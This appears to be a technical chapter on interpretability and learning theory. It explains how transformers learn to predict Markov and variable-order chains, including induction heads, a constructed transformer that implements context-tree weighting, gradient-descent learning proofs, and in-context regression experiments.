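In February 2024, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* had already tracked similar patterns through training, using two-layer attention-only transformers and first-order chains with two or three symbols. At first, the networks gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted from the overall symbol frequencies, before switching quite suddenly to the frequencies of the symbols that had followed the current one. The study identified these stages by measuring how far the network's predictions diverged from those of each simple strategy. During the long flat stretch in the loss, the predictions were closest to the overall frequencies. By the end of training, the attention in both layers matched that of the two-layer construction.

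On second-order chains, the networks went through one more stage, in which they used the last two symbols. This stage required several heads. Networks with three heads per layer came close to the optimum, while those with one did no better than a first-order predictor. One-layer networks never made the switch, even for first-order chains.

Evidence of this kind is stronger than a map of the finished network because it links a change in attention to a change in the predictions. But the same experiments also revealed an attention pattern with no apparent use. Shortly before the switch, the first layer had begun attending to symbols an odd number of steps back, such as three or five, although only the symbol one step back is useful for a first-order chain. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* traces this mathematically to gradient descent, which strengthens the weights for all odd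 distances while finding the right one. The wide stripes in the variable-order networks might likewise be partly a by-product of training. To find out whether a head matters, one would have to switch it off and measure the effect on the predictions.

### Attention weights and posterior probabilities

A head averages values much as the Bayesian predictor averages predictions, so one might interpret attention weights as posterior probabilities. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out which assumptions would make this interpretation correct.

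Suppose that exactly one position $j$ is the true source of the information a query needs, and that the query equals the key at that position plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior probability of position $j$ is then, up to a constant,

$$\ln \pi_j+\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\pi_j$ is its prior probability. If $\pi_j$ is proportional to $\exp(\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, the first and last terms cancel apart from a constant, leaving only the dot product. With $\sigma^2$ set to match the scale of the scores, the posterior probabilities are exactly the attention weights.

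Because a suitable prior exists for any finite set of keys, the weights of any attention head can be described as a posterior, even in an untrained network with random weights. The description is therefore no evidence that a network has learned Bayesian inference. The hypotheses also differ from those in CTW, whose blended form has a posterior over at most six suffix lengths, whereas an attention head distributes its weight over hundreds of positions. When a head gives a weight of 1/13 to each of 13 matching positions, the weights serve to calculate a frequency, and it would be odd to interpret each one as the probability that its position is the true source.

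A large attention weight doesn't necessarily have much influence on the prediction. As Chedid points out, moving weight $\delta$ from position 2 to position 1 changes the head's output by $\delta(v_1-v_2)$. If the suffix ca has always been followed by b, and the values encode only the following symbol, all the matching positions have the same value. The head can then distribute its weight among them in any way without changing its output. Even if the output changes, the change may not affect what later layers compute.

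The order of the operations also matters. Suppose a source has two symbols, and two equally probable suffix lengths give the symbol b probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The Bayesian prediction is their average, 0.70. If a network averaged the log odds and then applied the final softmax, it would predict 0.75. A network with the correct posterior weights can therefore still make the wrong prediction if it averages log odds instead of probabilities.

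### Choosing between simple and complex chains

Attention maps don't show the blending weights, so another approach is to look for signs of them in the predictions. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of first-order and third-order chains. A first-order chain can also be described as a third-order one, so a network could use third-order statistics for everything, but it would then learn more slowly from each sequence.

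The trained networks didn't do this. On new first-order sequences, their predictions were closest to the frequencies of what had followed the last symbol. On third-order sequences, they were closest to the frequencies after the last three. A mixture of first-order and second-order chains gave the corresponding result. Deora and colleagues explain this with the usual approximation for the log probability that a model of order $s$ assigns to a sequence of length $T$:

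$$\ln P(x_1\ldots x_T\mid s)\approx \text{best fit of order } s-\frac{A^s(A-1)}{2}\ln T$$

For three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 nats at order one and 154 nats at order three. The approximation exaggerates the difference for such short sequences, in which each three-symbol context occurs only about 11 times. Still, if both orders fit equally well, nearly all the posterior probability goes to the simpler one. If the chain is third-order, the better fit eventually outweighs the penalty, as it does in CTW.

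This preference depends on the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on third-order chains and tested them on first-order ones, the predictions no longer matched the first-order frequencies best. A Bayesian predictor would behave the same way, because its prior would give first-order chains no separate probability. The networks trained on orders one and three showed a weaker preference on second-order sequences, which they had never seen. Their predictions did not follow first-order statistics, but were almost equally close to second-order and third-order frequencies.

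Variable-order chains are harder. In the experiments by Deora and colleagues, one of two possible orders applied to the whole sequence. With a context tree, the network has to choose the order separately for each context. Still, the 2025 results are more direct evidence than a low average loss that transformers can infer the relevant length from the sequence itself.

The loss and attention patterns don't show how the transformers choose the right order, and Deora and colleagues list the internal mechanism as an open question. They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network without attention heads, on the same mixture of first-order and third-order chains. The LSTMs needed much more capacity, but the larger ones also learned to use the right order, so the behaviour doesn't require statistical induction heads or any other attention.

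## Proof by construction: transformer weights that compute the prediction

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi also asked whether a transformer can carry out CTW at all, regardless of what training produces. They specified suitable weights to prove that $D+2$ layers are enough. CTW updates a tree after every symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions at once. A network that imitated the updates one by one would need more layers for every additional symbol. In the blended form of the prediction, the recursion runs over suffix lengths, so one layer per length is enough and the calculations for all positions can run in parallel.

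For three symbols and $D=5$, the construction has seven layers and 26 heads:

| Layer | Heads | What the heads collect | What the feed-forward part computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | The five preceding symbols | Nothing |
| 2 | 6 | Frequencies of following and preceding symbols for each suffix length | Counts, smoothed frequencies and $\ln P_e$ for each suffix |
| 3 to 7 | 3 each | $\ln P_w$ for the children of one suffix | One log ratio of blending weights, and $\ln P_w$ for the next shorter suffix |

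A final output stage converts the log ratios into blending weights and averages the smoothed frequencies.

### Copying symbols and matching suffixes

Each position starts with its own symbol, some empty slots, and the position code $(1, \cos(i\pi/N), \sin(i\pi/N))$, where $N$ is the length of the context window. The last two numbers place the positions along a half circle. In layer 1, head $m$ multiplies the code by a rotation matrix that turns it back by $m$ steps, so the query at position $i$ is the code of position $i-m$. Its dot product with the code of position $j$ is $\cos((i-m-j)\pi/N)$, which is largest at $j=i-m$. Multiplying the scores by a large constant $c$ puts nearly all the attention on that position, and the head copies the symbol there into a slot reserved for that head. With $D$ such heads, every position holds its own symbol and the $D$ symbols before it. An attention map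 of one of these heads would show a stripe one cell wide, like some of the stripes in the trained networks.

Layer 2 has one head for each suffix length $l$ from 0 to $D$. The query contains the last $l$ symbols at the current position, and the key at position $j$ contains the $l$ symbols before $j$. Their dot product is the number of symbols that agree, so it reaches its maximum only where the whole suffix matches. When the scores are sharp enough, the head attends equally to those positions.

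So far this is an ordinary statistical induction head, but its values have two parts. One is the symbol at position $j$, which followed the earlier occurrence of the suffix. The other is the symbol just before that occurrence. The head therefore outputs two sets of proportions, which Zhou and colleagues call forward and backward statistics. For example, the backward statistics for the suffix a give the proportions of earlier a's that came after an a, a b and a c.

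### How the network recovers the counts

Because softmax weights add up to one, the heads' outputs are only proportions, but CTW also needs the counts. The network can recover them from the backward frequencies and the position number. If $g_s(q)$ is the proportion of occurrences of $s$ that $q$ followed, and $g^{\leftarrow}_s(q)$ the proportion that $q$ preceded, then at position $i$

$$n_{s_l}(q)= i\;\times\;\prod_{j=0}^{l-1} g^{\leftarrow}_{s_j}(x_{i-j})\;\times\; g_{s_l}(q)$$

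The product starts with the $i$ symbols in the sequence so far and narrows that total by extending the suffix one symbol at a time. Multiplying $i$ by the proportion of symbols that came after an occurrence of the current last symbol gives the number of observations for the suffix of length one. Multiplying that number by the suffix's backward frequency gives the number for length two, and so on. Multiplying by the forward frequency then gives the number of those occurrences that $q$ followed.

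In the worked example, the network is at position 6 after reading the initial a and the symbols b a b a b a. Half of the six symbols came after an a, and b followed a every time, so the number of b's after a is $6\times1\times\tfrac12=3$. After 60 alternating symbols, only the position number would be different, and the formula would give 30.

The formula also works for suffixes that have never occurred before. In that case a head has nothing to match and its forward output is meaningless, but one of the backward frequencies is zero, so the count is zero.

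This is not the only way to get counts out of a softmax. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the first symbol, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows what happens when a matching head also attends to it. Suppose the token gets $K$ times as much weight as each matching position, and its value is a uniform distribution over the $A$ symbols. The output for symbol $q$ is then

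$$\frac{K/A+n_s(q)}{K+N_s}$$

which is the add-$\alpha$ rule with $\alpha=K/A$. With $K=1$ and two symbols, the example gives $(0.5+3)/(1+3)=0.875$, the correct smoothed frequency of b after a, with no need for backward statistics or a feed-forward part. The head's attention to the token also reveals the number of matches. It is 1/4 when there are three matches and 1/31 when there are thirty. A trained network could therefore take counts into account without containing anything like the product above.

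### The upper layers

After layer 2, each position has the smoothed frequencies and $\ln P_e$ for all its suffixes. It also has $\ln P_w$ for the longest suffix, because $P_w = P_e$ at the maximum depth. It still lacks the values for the sibling contexts, such as aa and ba for a history ending in c, a.

However, aa and ba have probably occurred earlier in the sequence, and the transformer has already computed the value for each suffix at the position where it last occurred. The upper layers fetch these values. Layer 3 has one head for each symbol $q$ of the alphabet. Its query combines $q$ with the last $D-1$ symbols, so it matches positions whose suffix is that sibling. A second term, based on the position code, favours the most recent match. The head then copies the $\ln P_w$ stored there.

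With these values, the feed-forward part can compute the log ratio of $\omega_D$ to $\omega_{D-1}$ and apply the CTW recursion to get $\ln P_w$ for the suffix of length $D-1$. The next layer does the same one step further up the tree, so $D$ layers compute the weights in order from the longest suffix to the shortest. The output stage adds the log ratios, scales the weights to sum to one, and uses them to average the $D+1$ predictions.

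### An observation missing from the sibling values

The fetched $\ln P_w$ omits the symbol that followed the sibling's last occurrence, though the appendix of the 2026 version treats this value as up to date. The position with that occurrence calculated it before the next symbol arrived, and attention in a decoder can't add later information to a stored value.

The worked example shows the effect. The sequence ends in a, so the sibling is b. It last occurred at position 5, when an a had followed b only twice. The value stored there is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=0.375$, while the correct value, with all three a's, is 0.3125. The odds of length 1 against length 0 become

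$$\frac{0.3125\times0.375}{0.00488}=24$$

where exact CTW gives 20. The predicted probability of b is $(0.5+24\times0.875)/25=0.860$ instead of 0.857.

The difference is small here because the missing symbol was easy to predict. At the maximum depth, each sibling multiplies the odds in favour of the longest suffix by $1/p$, where $p$ is the smoothed frequency of the missing symbol before it appeared. This factor is $1/0.833=1.2$ in the example. With three symbols there are two siblings, and if $p$ is one third for both, the odds are nine times too high. The errors also accumulate up the tree because the upper layers combine incomplete values. With $D=5$, the longest contexts have only about six observations each, and every context except the current one can be missing one of them. The network as written would therefore rely too much on long suffixes. The error becomes unimportant in very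 long sequences, since each context lacks at most one observation.

A change to the design removes the error. The position after a sibling's last occurrence has the missing symbol, and its record from layer 1 includes the context before that symbol. Each position could therefore calculate $\ln P_w$ for the context before its own symbol, including that symbol in the count, and the upper heads could match on this context instead. In the example, the latest position with a b before it is the last one, whose count includes all three a's, so the odds are 20 to 1 again. The change requires no extra layers and at most about twice as many heads from layer 2 upwards. The theorem therefore appears sound, although the printed proof doesn't quite establish it.

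The printed upper layers also have some smaller flaws. The suffixes in their queries and keys are one symbol too short. Recency has the same scale in the scores as a matching symbol, so a sibling that last occurred more than half a window ago would score lower than the current position, which matches in all but one symbol. Multiplying the recency term by a number below one half corrects this. The proof also doesn't cover siblings that have never occurred. Their $\ln P_w$ should be zero, but softmax weights always sum to one, so the head would copy a value from a partly matching context. The backward frequencies show which siblings have never occurred, and a feed-forward part that still received them could set those values to zero.

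### Explicit weights, approximated functions and infinite sharpness

Zhou and colleagues give explicit matrices for the queries, keys and values in every layer, and set the feed-forward part of layer 1 to zero. For the feed-forward parts of the later layers and for the output stage, they rely on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a feed-forward network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem doesn't give the weights or the width needed for this particular function.

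The feed-forward parts have difficult functions to compute. The one in layer 2 has to recover the position number from its cosine and sine, multiply up to seven numbers together, and evaluate log-gamma functions of the results. For 1,536 symbols that are about equally common, $\ln P_e$ at the root is around −1,690. The blending weights depend on differences between such numbers, and an error of 0.18 changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, so the approximation at the root has to be accurate to about one part in ten thousand. The construction shows that attention can bring the necessary information together, but it provides much less evidence about whether a feed-forward part of realistic size could process it.

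The attention layers are exact only as the constant $c$ tends to infinity. With finite weights, some attention always goes to the wrong positions, and the $c$ needed to keep that share small varies greatly between layers. With the half-circle code and a window of 1,536, neighbouring positions have almost the same score, so $c$ must be about 2.5 million for layer 1 to put 99% of a head's attention on the right position. The difficulty comes from the code rather than from copying itself. In the similar construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, each distance has its own adjustable score, and raising the score for the correct distance by 12 has the same effect. Layer 2 can match suffixes with a much smaller $c$. If all contexts of length five are equally common, $c=7$ leaves less than 1% of the attention on incomplete matches.

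*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that at lower values, a matching head mixes in evidence from partial matches, with weights that grow exponentially with the number of matching symbols. This resembles a blend of suffix lengths, although the matching symbols don't have to be next to each other. Suppose a head matches one symbol and gives matching positions six times the weight of the others. In the alternating example, it predicts b with probability 6/7, the same as CTW after six symbols. But it also predicts 6/7 after two and eight symbols, when CTW gives 0.667 and 0.894. The head's sharpness is fixed and the mixture depends on the proportion of each kind of match, so without a beginning-of-sequence token, its prediction can't change as evidence accumulates in the same proportions.

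Trained transformers use this softness. In the fixed-order chain experiments in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, models without a beginning-of-sequence token relied on partial matches. Models with the token used it to add constant pseudo-counts, and matched the Bayesian predictor when each context's distribution was independent of the others. When contexts with a common suffix had similar distributions, the models with the token combined both mechanisms. The infinitely sharp heads in the proof are therefore a convenient limit, and trained heads may work better with finite sharpness.

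### Other constructions with the same output

Zhou and colleagues point out that a transformer could also implement CTW with just two layers. Layer 2 would have one head for every possible suffix, instead of one per suffix length. Each head would collect the statistics for its suffix, whether or not the sequence ended in it. Every position would have the data for the whole context tree, and one very wide feed-forward part could run the complete algorithm. For three symbols and $D=5$, layer 2 would need 364 heads, one per node of the tree.

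They rejected this design because the number of heads grows like $A^D$, which is far too many for language models with tens of thousands of tokens, and because the feed-forward part would be very hard to interpret. These are good reasons to prefer the deeper construction as an explanation, but they aren't evidence about how small networks trained on three symbols work. The two-layer design would make the same predictions as the seven-layer network without fetching anything from siblings or matching layers to suffix lengths.

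Fixed-order chains show more clearly how constructions can change while the target stays the same. The target is how often each symbol has followed the last $k$ symbols. The obvious construction has two layers, with $k$ heads in the first, one for each distance. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, found that trained networks needed fewer heads. Their single-head networks learned order-four chains with two layers and order-eight chains with three.

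A transformer can use fewer heads if it has more layers. If each position first combines its symbol with the one before, the next layer can combine two such pairs, and so on. The number of symbols in the record doubles with every layer, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Rajaraman and colleagues also found a construction with three layers for any $k$. Its first head copies all $k$ symbols at once as a weighted mixture, giving each symbol twice the weight of the next newer one. For the history b a a, the weights from oldest to newest are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the mixture is 4/7 b and 3/7 a. No other history of three symbols gives this mixture, because every whole number has only one binary form.

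To match suffixes, a head has to compare the mixture for the last $k$ symbols at the current position with the mixture for the $k$ symbols before each earlier position. Layer 1 computes one of these mixtures and layer 2 the other. Layer normalisation, a standard component, rescales the mixture vectors to the same length, so the dot product of two mixtures is largest exactly when they are the same. Layer 3 uses this dot product to find the matches.

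*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each. The two mixtures differ only in that the first includes the current symbol and the second includes a symbol one step older. The feed-forward part can therefore turn the second into the first by adding the current symbol and removing the oldest. To make the oldest symbol easy to identify, the construction weights the symbols by powers of three, so the oldest always has more than two thirds of the total weight.

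| Construction for order $k$ | Layers | Heads in layer 1 | How a position stores its suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per distance | 2 | $k$ | Separate slots |
| Repeated doubling | Grows with $\log k$ | 1 | Separate slots, filled over several layers |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | One weighted mixture |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | One weighted mixture |

The smaller networks need much greater precision. With $k=5$ and powers of three, the newest symbol has 1/121 of the weight in the mixture. The normalised mixtures for the suffixes aaaaa and aaaab are then nearly identical, with a dot product of 0.99997, so $c$ must be about 200,000 to separate them as well as $c=7$ does when the symbols have separate slots. Both papers note that the number of bits per parameter must grow in proportion to $k$.

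These mixtures also suggest another reading of the wide stripes in the attention maps of networks trained on variable-order chains. If the weights differ in the right way, such a head may be storing the whole suffix compactly instead of blurring it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports a pattern of this kind in a two-layer, single-head network trained on third-order chains, where first-layer attention increased from the newest to the oldest of the three preceding positions and was zero beyond them.

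### The meaning of an existence proof

The $(D+2)$-layer construction shows that a transformer with enough layers and sufficiently wide feed-forward parts can predict variable-order chains as well as CTW. If a trained transformer of that size does worse, the architecture is not the cause. The construction also gives later experiments a specific hypothesis to test about which quantities a network might compute and in what order.

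The construction doesn't establish a minimum number of layers. For $D=5$, it has seven layers, more than any network that Zhou and colleagues trained. The two-layer and four-layer networks that came so close to CTW therefore can't be running the construction layer by layer. They must be using a more compact method or an approximation. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the statistics from layer 2 are already enough for a feed-forward part to approximate the blending weights.

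Showing that a network can't compute something takes a different kind of proof. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision can compute the frequencies after the last three symbols, to within $1/3T$ on every sequence of length $T$, only if

$$2pH+dp+2\ge \frac{T}{3}$$

The bound holds for any weights, but it is too loose to explain why the one-layer networks in the variable-order experiments did so badly. With eight heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 11 bits of precision, the left side is 1,586, while the right side is only 512 for 1,536 symbols.

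The result for deeper networks without feed-forward parts or layer normalisation assumes that attention in all layers but the last depends only on position. Under this assumption, two layers with one head each can't match suffixes of four or more symbols exactly, and three layers can't match six or more. The standard networks that learned orders four and eight exceeded these limits, so their non-linear parts probably help to store or compare the suffixes. The assumption matters because a network could in principle use a completely different method.

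### Which constructions gradient descent reaches

Training might never find the weights of a given construction, so several studies have tried to prove that it does in simple cases. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, considered sequences in which each symbol depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. In a first-order Markov chain, for example, the parent is always the previous position. The pattern of parents is the same in all sequences, but the probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to learn the pattern in its weights and infer the probabilities from context.

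Gradient descent on a simplified two-layer attention network provably finds the parents. The gradient for the first layer's attention measures how informative each earlier position is about the current symbol, using the $\chi^2$-mutual information. In a chain with two equally common symbols that repeats the last symbol with probability 0.9, this is 0.64 for the symbol one step back and 0.41 for the one two steps back. The direct parent must have the highest value, because everything an older symbol reveals about the current symbol has to pass through the parent, and the link between the older symbol and the parent is noisy. The first layer therefore learns to copy the parent and the second learns to match it, which makes a statistical induction head.

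Nichani and colleagues also inspected the weights of trained networks and found the predicted structure. All entries outside three blocks stayed small. The block that compares positions in the first layer had converged to the pattern of parents, and the other two had converged to the identity matrix. When symbols had several parents, networks with enough heads learned to use a separate head for each parent, although the proof doesn't cover this case. Together with the graded attention of the single-head network on third-order chains, this suggests that the solution that training finds depends partly on the number of heads.

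Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extended the theory to symbols with several parents and to networks with a feed-forward part. In the network that training approaches, the first attention layer copies recent symbols, the feed-forward part selects some of them, and the second attention layer finds earlier positions where the selected symbols were the same. The feed-forward part selects the set of distances $S$ that maximises

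$$\tilde I(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{e}\frac{\mu(e\mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(e)}-1\right)\mu(Z_S)\right]$$

where $Z_S$ stands for the symbols at those distances and $\mu$ for their long-run probabilities. The bracket is large if these symbols reveal a lot about the next one. The last factor favours combinations that occur often, so it acts as a penalty on large sets. In the chain that repeats its last symbol, using only that symbol scores 0.32. Adding the one before it provides no new information and lowers the score to 0.26.

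The expectation is an average over all the sources in training, so the network settles on one set of distances and uses it for every later sequence. A learner of variable-order chains seems to face the same choice, but CTW has to infer the right length again for each new source, and separately for each context. The theory explains how training can lead to copying and matching, but it has no counterpart to the blending weights.

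Chen and colleagues also make training considerably easier in their proof. They assume that each head in the first layer already gives slightly more weight to a different distance, and that the second layer begins with almost uniform attention. They also train the feed-forward part, the first layer and the sharpness of the second layer's attention one after another, though training everything at once led to similar results in their experiments. The gap between the construction and the training result is even larger in *What One Cannot, Two Can*. Its construction works for chains of any order, but its training result covers only first-order chains, with most of the network already set to suitable values.

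No comparable proof exists for variable-order chains. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent could reach their construction. They expect this to be considerably harder to analyze because the construction needs the feed-forward parts and the additional layers.

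## Comparable experiments with hand-built parts in other networks

Researchers have compared hand-written parts with trained ones in networks for regression, language modelling and image recognition. In the context-tree hybrids, Zhou, Tian and Diggavi trained new layers around the constructed ones. Some other experiments compare hand-written weights with those of an ordinary trained network.

### Linear regression and weight interpolation

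In an in-context regression problem, the context contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ in which every $y_i$ is the same unknown linear function of $x_i$. The network has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. One way to do this is gradient descent, which starts with a guess for the linear function and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the initial guess is zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples gives the prediction

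$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

This looks like attention without the softmax, with $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query, $x_i$ as the keys and $y_i$ as the values. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) therefore removed the softmax and set the weights by hand so that a single attention layer performs exactly this step.

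Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer of the same kind from small random weights, using a new regression problem with ten examples and ten input dimensions each time. Its loss matched that of the hand-built layer, whose learning rate they had tuned. Equal loss is weak evidence that two layers make the same predictions, since predictions of 0.8 and 1.2 have the same squared error if the right answer is 1. So they also compared the layers' predictions on 10,000 new problems, along with their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each coordinate of $x_{\text{test}}$, and found that the layers agreed almost perfectly. Both layers' predictions are linear in $x_{\text{test}}$, so the sensitivities are the coefficients of the linear function that each layer has inferred from the context.

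Von Oswald and colleagues next interpolated the weights, averaging the trained ones with the hand-written ones and measuring the loss of the resulting layer. This test is stricter than comparing losses because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, and averaging those weights usually produces a bad network. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both leave the input unchanged, but with their average, (0, 0), the network always outputs zero. A low loss at the midpoint suggests that the two networks use corresponding weights in the same way, although the weights could still differ in ways that don't affect the loss.

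Before averaging the weights of the trained and hand-written layers, one has to remove differences known not to affect the output. Multiplying the product of the value and output matrices by a number and dividing the product of the key and query matrices by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. After a correction for this scaling, the averaged layer had the same loss as the other two, and the trained matrices visibly matched the hand-written ones.

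However, the architecture made any other result unlikely. Each example contributes a product of two linear expressions in $(x_i,y_i)$ to the prediction, one from the value and one from the match between key and query. In the gradient step, these contributions have the form $y_i$ times a coordinate of $x_i$. With more than one input dimension, the only way to produce all of them with the same value expression is to use $y_i$ as the value and $x_i$ as the key. Therefore, in this architecture but not in most transformers, a layer that makes the same predictions as the gradient step on every possible context must have the same weights, apart from scaling and entries that don't affect the prediction.

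Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the trained layer outside its training conditions. When they changed the range of the inputs, the layer's loss rose just as the loss did for gradient descent with the same fixed learning rate. They also applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied only once. When they used a damping factor of 0.75 for both methods, the layer's loss fell at the same rate as in repeated gradient descent.

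### Regression with several layers

A two-layer network that used the same weights twice did better than two steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues explained this with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{T})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all inputs in the context. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If $XX^T$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $\gamma=0.1$, the new eigenvalues are 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent converges faster when the eigenvalues are closer together. GD++ matched the trained network's loss, and interpolation worked again.

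The comparison was less conclusive for five layers that each had their own weights. To match the network, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a learning rate and a value of $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and hand-built weights increased the loss. They suggest that a better correction for equivalent weights might solve this. Alternatively, the trained network may do something else that GD++ with ten adjustable numbers can approximate. The transformers trained on context trees also have several layers with separate weights, plus softmax attention and feed-forward parts, so interpolation would probably be at least as hard for them.

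In the regression study, von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks to predict points on sine waves, with a feed-forward part before the attention layer. They trained all of one network, while in the other, a hybrid, they fixed the attention layer to the hand-written gradient step. The two networks reached similar losses and made similar predictions both before and after the attention layer used the examples. The hybrid's feed-forward part had to learn features that suited the gradient step. The fully trained network learned a similar function without this restriction, which is some evidence that its feed-forward part also computes such features and its attention layer does something like a gradient step.

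All these networks differ greatly from language models. When von Oswald and colleagues used softmax attention and layer normalisation, they could still explain the results after slight changes to the architecture, but the agreement was worse. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that the written matrices consist mostly of zeros, unlike those of real language models, and that the weights of real models keep changing during training instead of settling on the required values. These are reasonable grounds for caution in applying the regression result to language models, but they don't refute the hypothesis. A change of coordinates can turn a matrix full of zeros into one with hardly any, and weights can change together without altering what the network computes.

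### Inferring which past symbols matter

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) compares a construction with trained transformers on a problem closer to variable-order Markov chains. The source generates each symbol by picking one of the last $m$ positions at random and drawing the new symbol with probabilities that depend only on the symbol at that position. The table of these probabilities, $\pi$, is the same in every sequence, so a network can store it in its weights. The probabilities of picking each position, $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_m$, are different in every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the context.

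Like the blending weights in CTW, the $\lambda$'s are used to average several predictions. But each $\lambda$ belongs to a single past position, not to a suffix, and stays the same throughout a sequence, while CTW's weights depend on the current context. The Bayesian predictor for this source has no closed form, so the construction approximates it.

For each symbol in the sequence, the approximation calculates every past position's responsibility, which is the probability that the source picked that position if all were equally likely beforehand. Suppose the symbol is b, the symbol one step back gives b a probability of 0.9, and the symbol two steps back gives it 0.3. The two positions then have responsibilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The network averages each position's responsibility over the sequence, multiplies the averages by a constant $\beta$ and applies a softmax to estimate the $\lambda$'s.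 If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta=5$, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.27. This calculation is one step of mirror descent, which here adapts gradient descent to non-negative numbers that add up to one.

The construction needs three attention layers with one head each. In the first layer, the attention scores are the logarithms of the entries of $\pi$, so the softmax weights are exactly the responsibilities. Assuming equal odds, these weights are posterior probabilities, unlike those of a head that only collects frequencies. The second layer averages the responsibilities, and the third uses the averages to set its attention to the last $m$ positions. The output matrix, which also contains $\pi$, converts the result into a prediction.

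D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer transformers on sequences of various lengths and found that the trained networks predicted about as accurately as the construction and had similar attention maps. For one trained network with five symbols, they applied a softmax to each row of the first layer's attention matrix and compared the result with $\pi$. The first row of $\pi$ was 0.33, 0.21, 0.35, 0.01, 0.09, and the network had learned 0.32, 0.27, 0.35, 0.00, 0.06. Any good predictor has to store $\pi$ somewhere, but there would be no need for it in the first layer's attention scores unless the network used those scores to compare past positions, so the match is fairly specific evidence that the network performs the first step of the construction.

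The construction's single step of mirror descent is close to the Bayesian predictor for short sequences but not for long ones, and the trained three-layer networks also fell behind on long sequences. The construction falls behind partly because it uses average responsibilities. With a fixed $\beta$, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to the same weights after 50 symbols as after 5,000. A shared weakness is better evidence for a common mechanism than good performance by both, since training pushes every network towards the optimum. But it isn't decisive here, because the trained networks' weakness could come from having only three layers.

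Five-layer transformers did about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion describe this as a comparison of performance and don't claim that the networks carry out those two steps. For long sequences, results varied between training runs, and some networks did better than the two-step method. D'Angelo and Flammarion didn't swap layers between the constructed and trained networks in any of these comparisons.

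### Fixed heads in networks trained around them

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024) built statistical induction heads into several kinds of network and trained the rest of each network. Each of their artificial sequences contained 10 to 20 strings from a new random automaton, a machine that moves among 4 to 12 states and emits a symbol at each move. A fixed head of order $n$ finds earlier occurrences of the last $n$ symbols and gives them equal weight. Within the head, training adjusts only the matrices that transform the information it collects.

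Akyürek and colleagues inserted these heads into RetNet and GLA, two alternatives to the transformer that compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The table gives the average total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences, so zero is perfect) after training on 2,500 sequences:

| Network | No fixed heads | Order 1 | Orders 1 and 2 | Orders 1 to 3 |
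|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.310 | 0.229 | 0.217 |
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.302 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| Transformer | 0.203 | – | – | – |

With all three heads, both networks nearly matched an ordinary transformer, and their most probable symbol was more often one that the automaton could produce.

The heads also helped with natural text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on seven billion tokens, replacing two ordinary layers with sets of fixed heads that had the same number of parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, fell from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA and from 16.96 to 15.82 for the transformer. The transformer's log loss fell by about 0.07 nats per token. In GLA, heads of order one alone reduced perplexity only to 15.54, so the longer matches accounted for most of the gain. These results date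 from early 2024, and the models are very small by current standards. The gains may be smaller in models with enough capacity and data to learn such heads well.

The improvements show that the information from the fixed heads is useful, but not that the original networks used the same mechanism. If anything, they suggest that the networks didn't, because a network that already computed these statistics accurately would gain little from a second copy, and the transformer, the architecture best suited to learning such heads, improved most on natural text. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size don't learn the mechanism well from natural text. A lack of improvement would also have been ambiguous, since the heads could have been redundant or useless.

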